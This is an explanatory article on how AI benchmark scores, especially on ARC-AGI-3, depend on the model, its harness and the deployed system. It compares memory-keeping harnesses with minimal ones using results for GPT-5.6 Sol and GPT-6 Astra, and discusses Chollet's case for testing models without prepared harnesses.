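# What to test when judging whether an AI has general capability: the model, its memory and tools, or the whole deployed system

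## The parts of an AI system that a test can include

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its results usually appear as a single number beside a model's name. But a model never takes such a test alone. Other software assembles the text it receives, carries out its actions, keeps or discards the record of earlier steps, and ends the run. Changing that software can change the score a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So when someone announces that "an AI" has passed a test, they could mean the trained network, the network plus the notes and programs available to it, or a commercial product with all its settings. Anyone who reads the score as evidence of general capability has to choose one of these, and people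 often do so without saying which.

### Inside an agent

The central part is the *model*, which here means a large language model. This is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The model receives text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for people who build these systems, defines the model as having no memory between calls and no loop of its own.

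The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. OpenAI, describing its coding agent Codex, says the limit covers input and output together, so a very long input leaves less room for the answer. Apart from what the model learned in training and stores in its weights, everything it uses in a call must fit in the context window.

Many current models write *private reasoning* before the visible reply. Providers tend to keep it hidden, even from testers. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, could store Astra's reasoning and pass it back to the model, but could not read it. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much of this reasoning the model produces. Using the same setup throughout, ARC Prize measured 17.5% for Astra at low effort, 62.7% at maximum and, oddly, 35.2% with the setting at "none". The same model can therefore get very different scores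 even when the surrounding software stays the same.

*Memory* can be stored in several places. Hugging Face calls the conversation history and tool results in the context window short-term memory. Long-term memory is kept in files or databases outside the model, which can use it only when something fetches it into the context. The weights also retain information from training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark of that name, gives an example. Testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some older ARC puzzles, which encode colours as integers. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the encoding, yet the model's reasoning used the right colours, presumably because such puzzles were well represented in its training data. In unusual cases, the weights also change during a test. Test-time training, which updates a network on the tasks it is being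 tested on, reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set in the 2024 competition.

A *tool* is anything outside the model that it can call on, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a file system. The model can only output a structured request to use a tool. Other software executes the request and pastes the result into the model's next input.

That other software is the *harness*. It builds the model's input, carries out the model's actions, manages its memory and determines when a run ends. Many papers call it a *scaffold*. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats, and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but acknowledges that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader meaning is more useful for discussing what a test measures.

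An *agent* is a model and a harness running together on a task. The *deployed system* is the agent as users get it, with product settings, tools, safeguards and updates. For example, when OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If OpenAI later changed a default setting, users would have a slightly different system under the same name.

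### One turn of a run

ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because little happens on each turn. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The possible actions are at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell.

The harness first assembles an input, starting with the *system prompt*, the model's standing instructions. In April 2026 these told the model that it was playing a game and should win, that it should reply with the exact action it wanted, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. The harness then adds the current grid as text and whatever it has kept from earlier turns. It sends all of this to the model provider with a few settings, which ARC Prize's testing policy lists as the model name, the reasoning level and the token limits. Other harnesses for the same games send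 much more. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that supplies the grid as both text and an image, along with recent history and an overview of stored memories, reusable skills and helper agents.

After the model reasons and replies, the harness has to find an action in the reply. The harness in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* accepts either free text containing the name of an available action or a structured message with exactly one action in it. A click also needs two coordinates between 0 and 63. If a structured message is malformed, the harness tries again. It passes a valid action to the game, receives a new grid, records the step and checks whether to stop. The run ends if the model wins. To keep costs down, ARC Prize also ends the run once the model has used five times the median human's number of actions on a level. Otherwise, the next turn begins.

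Coding agents repeat the same cycle, but their actions are commands and file edits, and one user request may lead to hundreds of them. The model itself ends the cycle by writing a final message to the user, as InfoQ (2026) explains in its account of Codex.

Routine parts of this procedure, such as the required format for replies, can decide a score. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses on very small models. One harness, mini-swe-agent, ended fifteen of eighteen runs of a 0.75-billion-parameter model because the replies kept breaking its required format. It ended fifteen runs of a model more than twice that size for the same reason. Those runs mostly measured whether the models could follow the harness's formatting rules, and hardly measured whether they could do the work.

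### The same loop in symbols

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$, that alternate with the model $m$ during a task $x$. The state $s_t$ is everything the system holds at step $t$: the history so far, files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget.

First $C_h$ builds the context, the text that actually reaches the model, out of the state:

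$$c_t = C_h(s_t).$$

Next the model replies. Its *policy* $\pi_m$ assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given context, and the action $a_t$ is one draw from those probabilities (the sign $\sim$ means "drawn from"):

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

Then $U_h$ carries out the action in the environment, collects the observation $o_t$ that comes back and updates the state. Chance can play a part here too, so the result is again a draw:

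$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t, x).$$

The stopping rule $T_h$ checks the state before each step, and the run continues as long as the rule returns 0. After the run, the task's scoring function converts the full record into a number between 0 and 1. This number is a score for the pair $(m, h)$, since both contributed to every line of the record.

In these formulas, $\pi_m$ takes the context $c_t$ as input, never the state $s_t$. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same setup, with the context written as $c(s_t)$. Because the model has access only to the part of the state that the harness exposes and retains nothing from step to step, the paper attributes adaptation, recovery from errors and coherence over long runs to the harness.

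This seems too strong. The model's output goes into the next state, so a model that writes good notes improves its own later contexts, provided the harness carries the notes along. Astra did this in ARC Prize's minimal setup. It invented a shorthand in which `14+=(59,11)`, for example, recorded where to click in order to lengthen a certain mechanism. The harness kept the note, but it contributed nothing to the content. (Whether notes of this kind should count as the model's own memory is a separate argument.)

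### How a long game keeps or loses a discovery

Since the model retains nothing between calls, the harness has to send the history again each time. The total text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. According to InfoQ, Codex reduces the computation by reusing results from previous calls, but caching does not enlarge the context window, so as the conversation grows, some of the text eventually has to be removed.

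For example, a model might play a game in the style of ARC-AGI-3. On turn 10 it pulls a lever and two gates swap places. It works out in its private reasoning that the lever swaps only gates of the same colour, but its visible reply is just "pull lever". On turn 200 it needs that rule to find the way out.

If the harness discards private reasoning after each action, the rule is gone by turn 11. The history still shows the lever and the grids before and after, so the model can infer the rule again, but each time it uses more tokens and may get the rule wrong. With *retained reasoning*, the harness passes the earlier private reasoning back at each later step, so the rule stays available as long as it fits in the context window. The model would also have kept the rule if it had written it in its visible reply, so the quality of visible notes matters a lot in a minimal harness.

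The context has limited room, so *rolling truncation* drops the oldest messages once the history passes a limit. In the ARC-AGI-3 harness that OpenAI examined in July 2026, the limit was 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids. The lever pull from turn 10 therefore drops out of the context around turn 52, and the model loses the evidence it could have used to work out the rule again. The tester's disk may well hold a complete recording of turn 10. In the notation above, the discovery can still be in $s_t$ after $C_h$ has stopped putting it into $c_t$.

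*Compaction* replaces the long history with a summary. If the summary includes "lever swaps gates of the same colour", the model still has the rule at turn 200, and the rule takes up only a few tokens. If it includes only "lever moves gates", the model has half the rule and no way to check it. The result depends heavily on who writes the summary, and often the model does. In the test harness that Wang and colleagues built, the same model condenses the older history while recent exchanges stay unchanged, and the tokens it spends on this count towards the run's budget. Compaction is hard to assign to either the model or the harness, because the harness triggers it and the model writes the summary.

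OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and uses both retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards reasoning gives those models less information to work with and puts them in conditions unlike their training.

### Two senses of "harness"

The word "harness" causes some of the confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces it from the Old French *harneis*, meaning war gear, to the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart, and then to software engineering. In software engineering, a *test harness* is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs code under controlled conditions so engineers can observe it. Machine learning researchers adopted the term for the *evaluation harness*, which runs a system through standard tasks and grades the results. People later applied the term to the software that lets a model act.

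Both senses of "harness" are in common use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the evaluation harness as the software that assigns tasks, records the steps, grades them and adds up the scores, and the agent harness as the software that processes inputs and coordinates tool calls. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the agent harness and the model together. De Macedo distinguishes the two harnesses by their loops. The evaluation harness runs an outer loop from task to task, while the agent harness runs an inner loop within each task, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

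*When Agents Fail* (2026), which runs several models in several harnesses, counts a run as operationally valid only if it ends normally and hands over output that the benchmark's evaluator can score, whether or not the answer is right. An agent could in principle do the task and still fail to hand over output that can be scored.

One program often does both jobs. ARC Prize's benchmarking software goes through the games and produces scorecards, and it also parses each reply and chooses what to send next. This overlap helps explain why ARC Prize seemed to reverse its position. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper stated in April that the official leaderboard would use no harness, but by September ARC Prize was reporting scores from a "Standard harness". The April setup already had a system prompt and a rule for carrying replies forward, so it was a harness under the broad definition. De Macedo's narrower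 definition might exclude it. He requires a loop, tools, control mechanisms, and context management that responds to the content of the task, and he excludes mechanical cuts by length, such as the April setup's rolling truncation.

### Five things a test can measure

A test can include as little as the network or as much as the whole product, with many options in between. Five options recur in actual tests, listed here from smallest to largest.

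1. **The model with a single prompt.** The task goes in and an answer comes out. ARC Prize tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its older benchmarks of static grid puzzles, in this way, with no agent harness and no tools on the tester's side.
2. **The model in a minimal harness.** A plain loop, the same for every model, lets it act over many turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness is of this kind: the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep.
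3. **The model with its provider's memory features.** The loop stays, but the provider's own methods for retaining reasoning and compacting long histories replace the plain ones. ARC Prize calls its version the Provider Adapter.
4. **The model with tools and a code sandbox.** The agent can write and run programs in a closed-off environment. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote itself a maze solver for one ARC-AGI-3 game and then added modules for combat and for moving patrols. The winner of a mid-2026 competition prize, which ARC Prize (2026) describes, got a small open model to play the games by running Python.
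5. **The deployed product.** Here the test uses what customers use. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, working inside Codex, beat a randomised daily challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*.

The order is only approximate, and the largest object may not be the most capable. A product can have fewer tools than a research sandbox, and its safeguards may block things the same model would do elsewhere.

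Hardly anyone tests a bare model. Even a single call to a provider's *API* (the interface through which outside programs use a model) comes with a prompt, a token limit and a level of reasoning effort that somebody chose. ARC Prize leaves provider-side tools such as code execution off by default and promises to declare any exception, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that a model could be using its own tools behind an API that testers cannot inspect. Researchers who run open weights on their own machines, as Wang and colleagues did with five models, avoid these hidden features but still have to choose the serving software and the size of the context window.

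The line between model and harness also moves over time. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, getting a model to write out its intermediate steps began as a harness that outside researchers built around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually sold the result as a model, o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. If so, a test of "the model" alone will gradually include capabilities that earlier testers would have attributed to the harness.

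### Two meanings of "general"

"General capability" is also ambiguous. It can mean breadth, which is the range of tasks a system can do, or learning efficiency, which is how little experience the system needs before it can do something new. ARC Prize uses the second meaning, which comes from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A system can appear strong in the first sense and weak in the second. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*.

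Breadth and efficiency also affect the choice among the five objects differently. If the standard is breadth, a tool that lets an agent do more kinds of task is a straightforward gain. If it is efficiency, testers must decide what to count. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions that affect the game, but not reasoning steps, internal tool calls or retries. An agent with a code sandbox can write a simulator of the game and try a thousand moves in it, and only the move it then plays is counted. ARC Prize's human testers, whose action counts set the standard, had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

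## One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses and got two very different scores. In September, ARC Prize did the same with GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games. Each pair of scores comes from a single model, so the gap between them is due to the harness and some luck. Comparing the two pairs also gives a rough idea of how much the model mattered. The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, changed both the model and the harness.

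### The games and the score

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels whose rules the player has to discover. Random key presses sometimes solve the easy first level, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player can rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, physics and other agents. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them finished it. The benchmark has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their APIs, and 55 fully private games for the competition.

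The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they took, and uses the upper median (third place out of four or five) as the human baseline. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, its efficiency is $h/a$ and its credit for the level is $(h/a)^2$. With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% credit, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An AI gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish.

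An AI that beats the baseline earns extra credit up to a cap, and the paper's formula and prose disagree about the cap. The formula limits the ratio first and squares it afterwards:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

This would allow 132% on a single level, while the prose gives 115% as the maximum. The current scoring page in ARC Prize's documentation settles the question, since it gives 1.15 as the most a level can receive. The rule in force is therefore

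$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

The difference matters because extra credit on one level can make up for a poor result on another. Suppose an AI earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. On the last level, it can take about 20% more actions than the baseline under the current rule, or 68% more under the paper's formula, and still score 100% for the game.

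At launch, the baseline was the second-best human, and players earned no extra credit for beating it because each level's score was capped at 100%. ARC Prize later changed both rules. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one bad early guess could dominate a player's score under the old baseline. The cap also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

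The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the game has $n$ levels and the AI finishes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term prevents extra credit from making up for unfinished levels. A player who finishes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well they play. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the scores for all games.

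These weights probably make memory more important. The public games have 183 levels in total, or about seven per game, according to a scoreboard from the software vendor Agno. In a seven-level game, the last three levels carry 64% of the weight. The history is longest during those levels, so a harness that drops old messages hurts performance most on the levels that count most toward the score.

A score of 62.7% also doesn't mean the AI won 62.7% of the games. An AI could get that score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and getting stuck early in others. Current models seem closer to the second pattern. ARC Prize observes that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

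A score of 100% also doesn't represent the average person. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline, though they would presumably lower an average. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### OpenAI changes two settings

On ARC Prize's leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4%. OpenAI reviewed Sol's attempts and found that it spent a long time on each action but made little progress. The official harness discarded private reasoning after every action and used rolling truncation, so Sol had access to its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them.

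OpenAI then rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the newer of its two developer interfaces, turned on retained reasoning, and replaced rolling truncation with compaction. The history limit also changed from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, but OpenAI considers these nearly equal because most of the text is grids, which its models process at one token per character.

On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says the model used fewer tokens because it no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

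This is good evidence that the official harness substantially lowered Sol's score. It is weaker evidence about why, since OpenAI reports only a combined score for the two settings. OpenAI also had an interest in the result and ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. Still, the two settings are general features of its API and contain nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3, so tricks that rely on already knowing the answers seem an unlikely explanation for the gain.

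The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the record at the time, 30.2% by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, and ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the record came from a single effort setting, "high", because the testing window was short. The two figures differ in the games, the harness and possibly the effort, so they can't show which model is better.

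It isn't clear that the official harness had treated the two companies equally, either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's API already offered. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were off limits but that general API settings open to every user were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each provider uses different settings, and was willing to accept it as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. (ARC Prize still wanted one plain harness for comparisons between companies.)

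### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

When Astra launched in September, ARC Prize published results from both kinds of harness at six levels of reasoning effort. All scores below are for the semi-private games. The last column shows the difference between the two harnesses' scores at the same effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
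| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, so they compare maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly affects them in the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie within 3.2 points. One game accounts for 1.8 points, and ARC Prize scores a single run of each setup without averaging, so the differences within the Provider Adapter column could easily be due to chance.

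Runs at lower effort usually cost more. In the Provider Adapter, the cost rose steadily as effort fell, presumably because a model that thinks less needs more turns, and each turn means paying for the history again. Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost about $475 per game, and its best run in the Provider Adapter cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

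ARC Prize also found that Astra ran about 3.66 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. This comparison includes the public games, but covers only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. The 80 games and six effort levels make 480 combinations, so the comparison leaves out nearly two thirds of them, including all those that Astra failed in the Standard harness.

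All twelve runs cost more than ARC Prize's rules seem to allow. Its testing policy limits any semi-private run to $10,000, and a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* restricts the board to systems that cost less than that. Read literally, these rules would have prevented the runs and kept Astra off the board.

### The rows with little or no reasoning

In the bottom row of the table, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The TNW technology news article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this row as its strongest evidence and concludes that the scaffolding beat the reasoning setting outright. That is correct, but the reasoning setting is only one control on the model. The run at "none" still used Astra's full network, with everything it had learned in training,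 so the row doesn't show how a weaker network would have done in the same harness.

It's also unclear what the adapter was retaining. If "none" switches off private reasoning, the adapter has no reasoning to pass back, so the 61.5-point gain must come from something else, such as compaction or a fuller record of the conversation. If the gain comes from retained reasoning, the model must be doing some reasoning despite the setting. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning, so it's hard to check which explanation is right.

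On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high at "none" as at "low", even though "low" should allow more thinking. Without private reasoning, the model may work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At "low", it might think briefly in private, write a short reply, and lose the thinking on the next turn. The "none" run was the most expensive in the table, which is consistent with this explanation, though extra turns would also raise the cost. Chance might have contributed, but 17.7 points is a large gap across 55 games. ARC Prize publishes replays of its runs, so someone could test the explanation by comparing the length of the visible replies at the two settings.

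If the explanation is right, the Standard harness partly measures whether a model happens to put its reasoning where the harness keeps it. A model could lose points for a habit that doesn't harm its users, because the products they use retain the reasoning anyway.

### What the Provider Adapter carries, and for whom

ARC Prize says the adapter preserves reasoning "between requests" and compacts longer conversations. A request is one call to the model, so the reasoning carries over from one turn to the next within a game.

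ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't mention saving lessons from a finished run and giving them to a new one. Some press accounts said that the adapter carries knowledge from one attempt to the next, perhaps because ARC Prize writes that the model can "reuse prior work". If Astra fails a level and restarts it within the same run, the conversation presumably continues and still includes the failure. Human testers could also restart a level and remember what had gone wrong.

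Some harnesses do carry knowledge between attempts, which changes what the test measures. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes one in which agents write manuals for the games and later agents read them. GPT-5.6 reached 100% on the public games this way, and Google's much lighter Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.42% using GPT-5.6's manuals. These results are interesting as evidence about teaching, but ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test how agents handle unfamiliar games, and a game is no longer unfamiliar to an agent that starts with a manual.

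Press accounts also conflict about whether other companies could use the adapter. The software blogger Simon Willison called it OpenAI's custom harness, and Buntz (2026) described it as "custom" in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. TNW attributed the adapter to OpenAI too but added that it relies on documented API features that any developer can call.

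OpenAI's rivals can have adapters of their own. ARC Prize's testing policy defines the Provider Adapter as a harness that uses whatever context-management features the provider has designed, and it doesn't mention OpenAI. Gemini couldn't run on OpenAI's reasoning format, but it could be tested with Google's equivalent. The remaining unfairness is the one Chollet described, which is that a company with poor memory features, or none, will do worse in this condition even if its model is just as good.

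Later scores suggest that OpenAI's rivals have taken up the option. ARC Prize's *Results* page, in its list to 20 November 2026, gives 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Probably not all of these scores came from the Standard harness, but this is a guess because the list doesn't name the harness.

That omission also leads readers to compare scores from different harnesses. The same column gives GPT-6 99.95% and GPT-5.6 7.78%, but the first figure matches the Provider Adapter and the second comes from the Standard harness. The same comparison misled people in September, when TNW printed it in its launch coverage without mentioning the harness, and later corrected itself. ARC Prize's policy is to label every result with its harness, and its Astra post does so, but the summary list needs the label at least as much.

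### How much came from the model?

We can separate the two influences by putting Sol and Astra in a two-by-two table. All four figures are for maximum reasoning effort, so Astra's adapter score here is 98.6% instead of 99.9%.

| | Plain harness | Memory-keeping harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
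| Gain from the model | 49.4 points | 60.3 points | |

Replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by about 55 points on average. Replacing the plain harness with one that keeps memory raised it by about 30. The memory harness helped Astra more than it helped Sol, so the two gains aren't independent. There is therefore no exact way to divide the 98.6 points between the model and the harness.

Still, the question of which change mattered more has a simple answer. Call Sol's two scores $a$ (plain) and $b$ (memory-keeping), and Astra's $c$ and $d$ in the same order. The average gain from the model minus the average gain from the harness is

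$$\frac{(c-a)+(d-b)}{2}-\frac{(b-a)+(d-c)}{2}=c-b.$$

The comparison comes down to Astra in the plain harness, which scored 62.7%, and Sol in the memory-keeping one, which scored 38.3%. This is evidence against TNW's headline. The harness does explain Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, since nothing else of substance changed, but Sol remained far behind Astra with much the same help. TNW is more careful in the article itself, where it calls the like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% enormous.

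Astra's score is at the ceiling. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Without a cap, taking half as many actions as the baseline would earn four times the normal credit, but with the cap, the score has no room to reflect further improvement. This distorts the size of both gains for Astra, but it can't change which gain is larger, because $d$ drops out of the formula.

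The mixture of public and semi-private games is a more serious worry, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. The April paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI. The current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones, and accepts a submission only if its two scores are within 15 points of each other. Sol's plain scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better. Even if the policy is right, adding the full 15 points to Sol's 38.3% gives 53.3%, which is still below Astra's 62.7%, though the 15 points are the policy's limit and not a difference measured for Sol.

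The harnesses weren't identical across the two rows, either. OpenAI built the memory-keeping harness for Sol, and ARC Prize ran the one for Astra. The obvious remedy is to run Sol in the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games, but the November list still has only the old 7.78% for GPT-5.6. (The GPT-6.1 Sol on that list, with 96.37%, is a later model with a confusingly similar name.)

The answer could also change with the effort setting. Astra at low effort scored 17.5% in the Standard harness, well below Sol's 38.3% with memory at maximum effort. Sol has no matching low-effort scores, so we can't say whether the model would still matter more than the harness at low effort.

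The biggest limit is that the table contains only two kinds of harness. On Agno's scoreboard, Sol scored 96.15% on the public games in a run labelled "cold", which seems to mean that it started without manuals. Replacing 38.3% with that figure makes $c-b$ negative, so the harness matters more than the model. TNW mentions a similar case, in which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with an Nvidia harness. Agno's figure is a vendor's own result on games its engineers could study in advance, so it deserves less trust than ARC Prize's runs. Still, the finding that the model mattered more applies only to these two models with and without ordinary memory features, and a harness with more features could reverse it.

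## The case for testing every model through one minimal interface

If a rich enough harness can affect a score more than the model does, one response is to keep harnesses out of the score as far as possible. ARC Prize takes this position. It wants to judge general capability by testing every company's model through the same plain interface, with no task-specific help. The case rests partly on a theory of intelligence and partly on an argument about fair comparison, which someone could accept while rejecting the theory.

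### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by supplying prior knowledge or training data. They can write a winning strategy into the program, or give it enough examples that it can handle a new case by looking up a similar old one. A chess program built this way can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts.

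Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}},$$

and the full definition averages this over a stated range of tasks and over the ways a system might train for them. The terms come from algorithmic information theory, where the complexity $H(x)$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let $A_0$ be the system before it starts practising. The system's priors are the share of the solution it already has:

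$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid A_0)}{H(S)}.$$

Here $H(S\mid A_0)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with the help of $A_0$. Generalisation difficulty is the share that is still missing when one has both $A_0$ and the best solution to the training examples, $R$:

$$D=\frac{H(S\mid R,A_0)}{H(S)}.$$

If a developer has put the whole solution into the system, $H(S\mid A_0)$ is zero. Then $P=1$ and $D=0$, and the task contributes nothing no matter how well the system performs.

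The formula has no separate term for a harness. If the tester counts the harness as part of the system, any strategy in it counts as a prior and lowers the result. In principle, a tester could therefore allow any harness and adjust the score for its contents. Nobody can do this in practice, because no general method exists for computing the length of the shortest program, so excluding harnesses serves as a crude substitute. Chollet introduced the ARC benchmark in the same paper and listed as one of its weaknesses that he had not quantified how much generalisation its tasks demand.

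### Developer-aware generalisation

Chollet distinguishes two standards for calling a task new. The weaker one requires only that the system has not met the task before. The stronger one, *developer-aware generalisation*, requires that the people who built the system have not met it either. Suppose a developer learns that a test will involve mazes and adds a maze solver to a system that has never seen a maze. The system's success would meet the weaker standard but not the stronger one, because the developer knew about the mazes and prepared the system for them.

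The argument against harnesses then runs roughly as follows.

1. A system can do well at a task through preparation or by adapting to something new, and the score may be the same either way.
2. General intelligence is the ability to adapt efficiently to something new.
3. Developers who know the tasks can do some of the preparation and build it into the system.
4. A score is therefore good evidence of general intelligence only if neither the system nor its developers prepared for the tasks.
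5. A harness can contain such preparation, in the form of strategy instructions, well-chosen tools or a helpful way of displaying the board.
6. So a test of general intelligence should exclude harnesses that someone prepared for it.

The definition of intelligence in the list is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough for much of the argument. If a system succeeds without preparation, we have better grounds for expecting it to cope with the next unfamiliar task, whatever we call the ability. But the weaker claim doesn't show that a system with very wide competence and poor efficiency lacks general intelligence.

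The conclusion excludes only harnesses that someone prepared for the test, so it doesn't rule out a feature that stores old conversations for every customer of an API.

### The rules at the launch of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's policy in March 2026 went further than this conclusion. Its official leaderboard would test every model with the same short system prompt and no harness or tools. No frontier model scored above 0.5% at launch. The leaderboard was meant to help the public judge how close these models were to human-level general intelligence, so ARC Prize wanted to discount any gains from targeting the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of targeting and calls both overfitting.

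*Task-specific overfitting* means preparing for particular games. To show how easy this is, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. The program has no intelligence in Chollet's sense, since it starts with all the solutions. This is one reason ARC Prize refuses to put public-set scores on the official leaderboard.

*Domain-specific overfitting* means preparing a system for the type of game. A company could train a model on many synthetic games in the same style, or an engineer could write a harness with strategies for exploring them. ARC Prize counts even the choice of tools as a possible form of human help. It wants to measure the intelligence of the AI system, not that of whoever designed a special version of it for ARC-AGI-3.

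ARC Prize gave harness builders a separate community leaderboard, with self-reported scores that it didn't normally verify. It expected their work to be economically valuable but warned against treating the scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. Its testing policy now provides for a light review of community entries and allows exceptional open-source ones to move to the verified leaderboard if they pass a check on semi-private tasks.

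The paper compares the official test to a person walking into a test centre for the first time. ARC Prize had such a centre in San Francisco, where 486 people tried candidate games without instructions. Each person had one attempt per game and couldn't go back to a completed level. ARC Prize kept only games that people had solved under these conditions, without training or outside tools.

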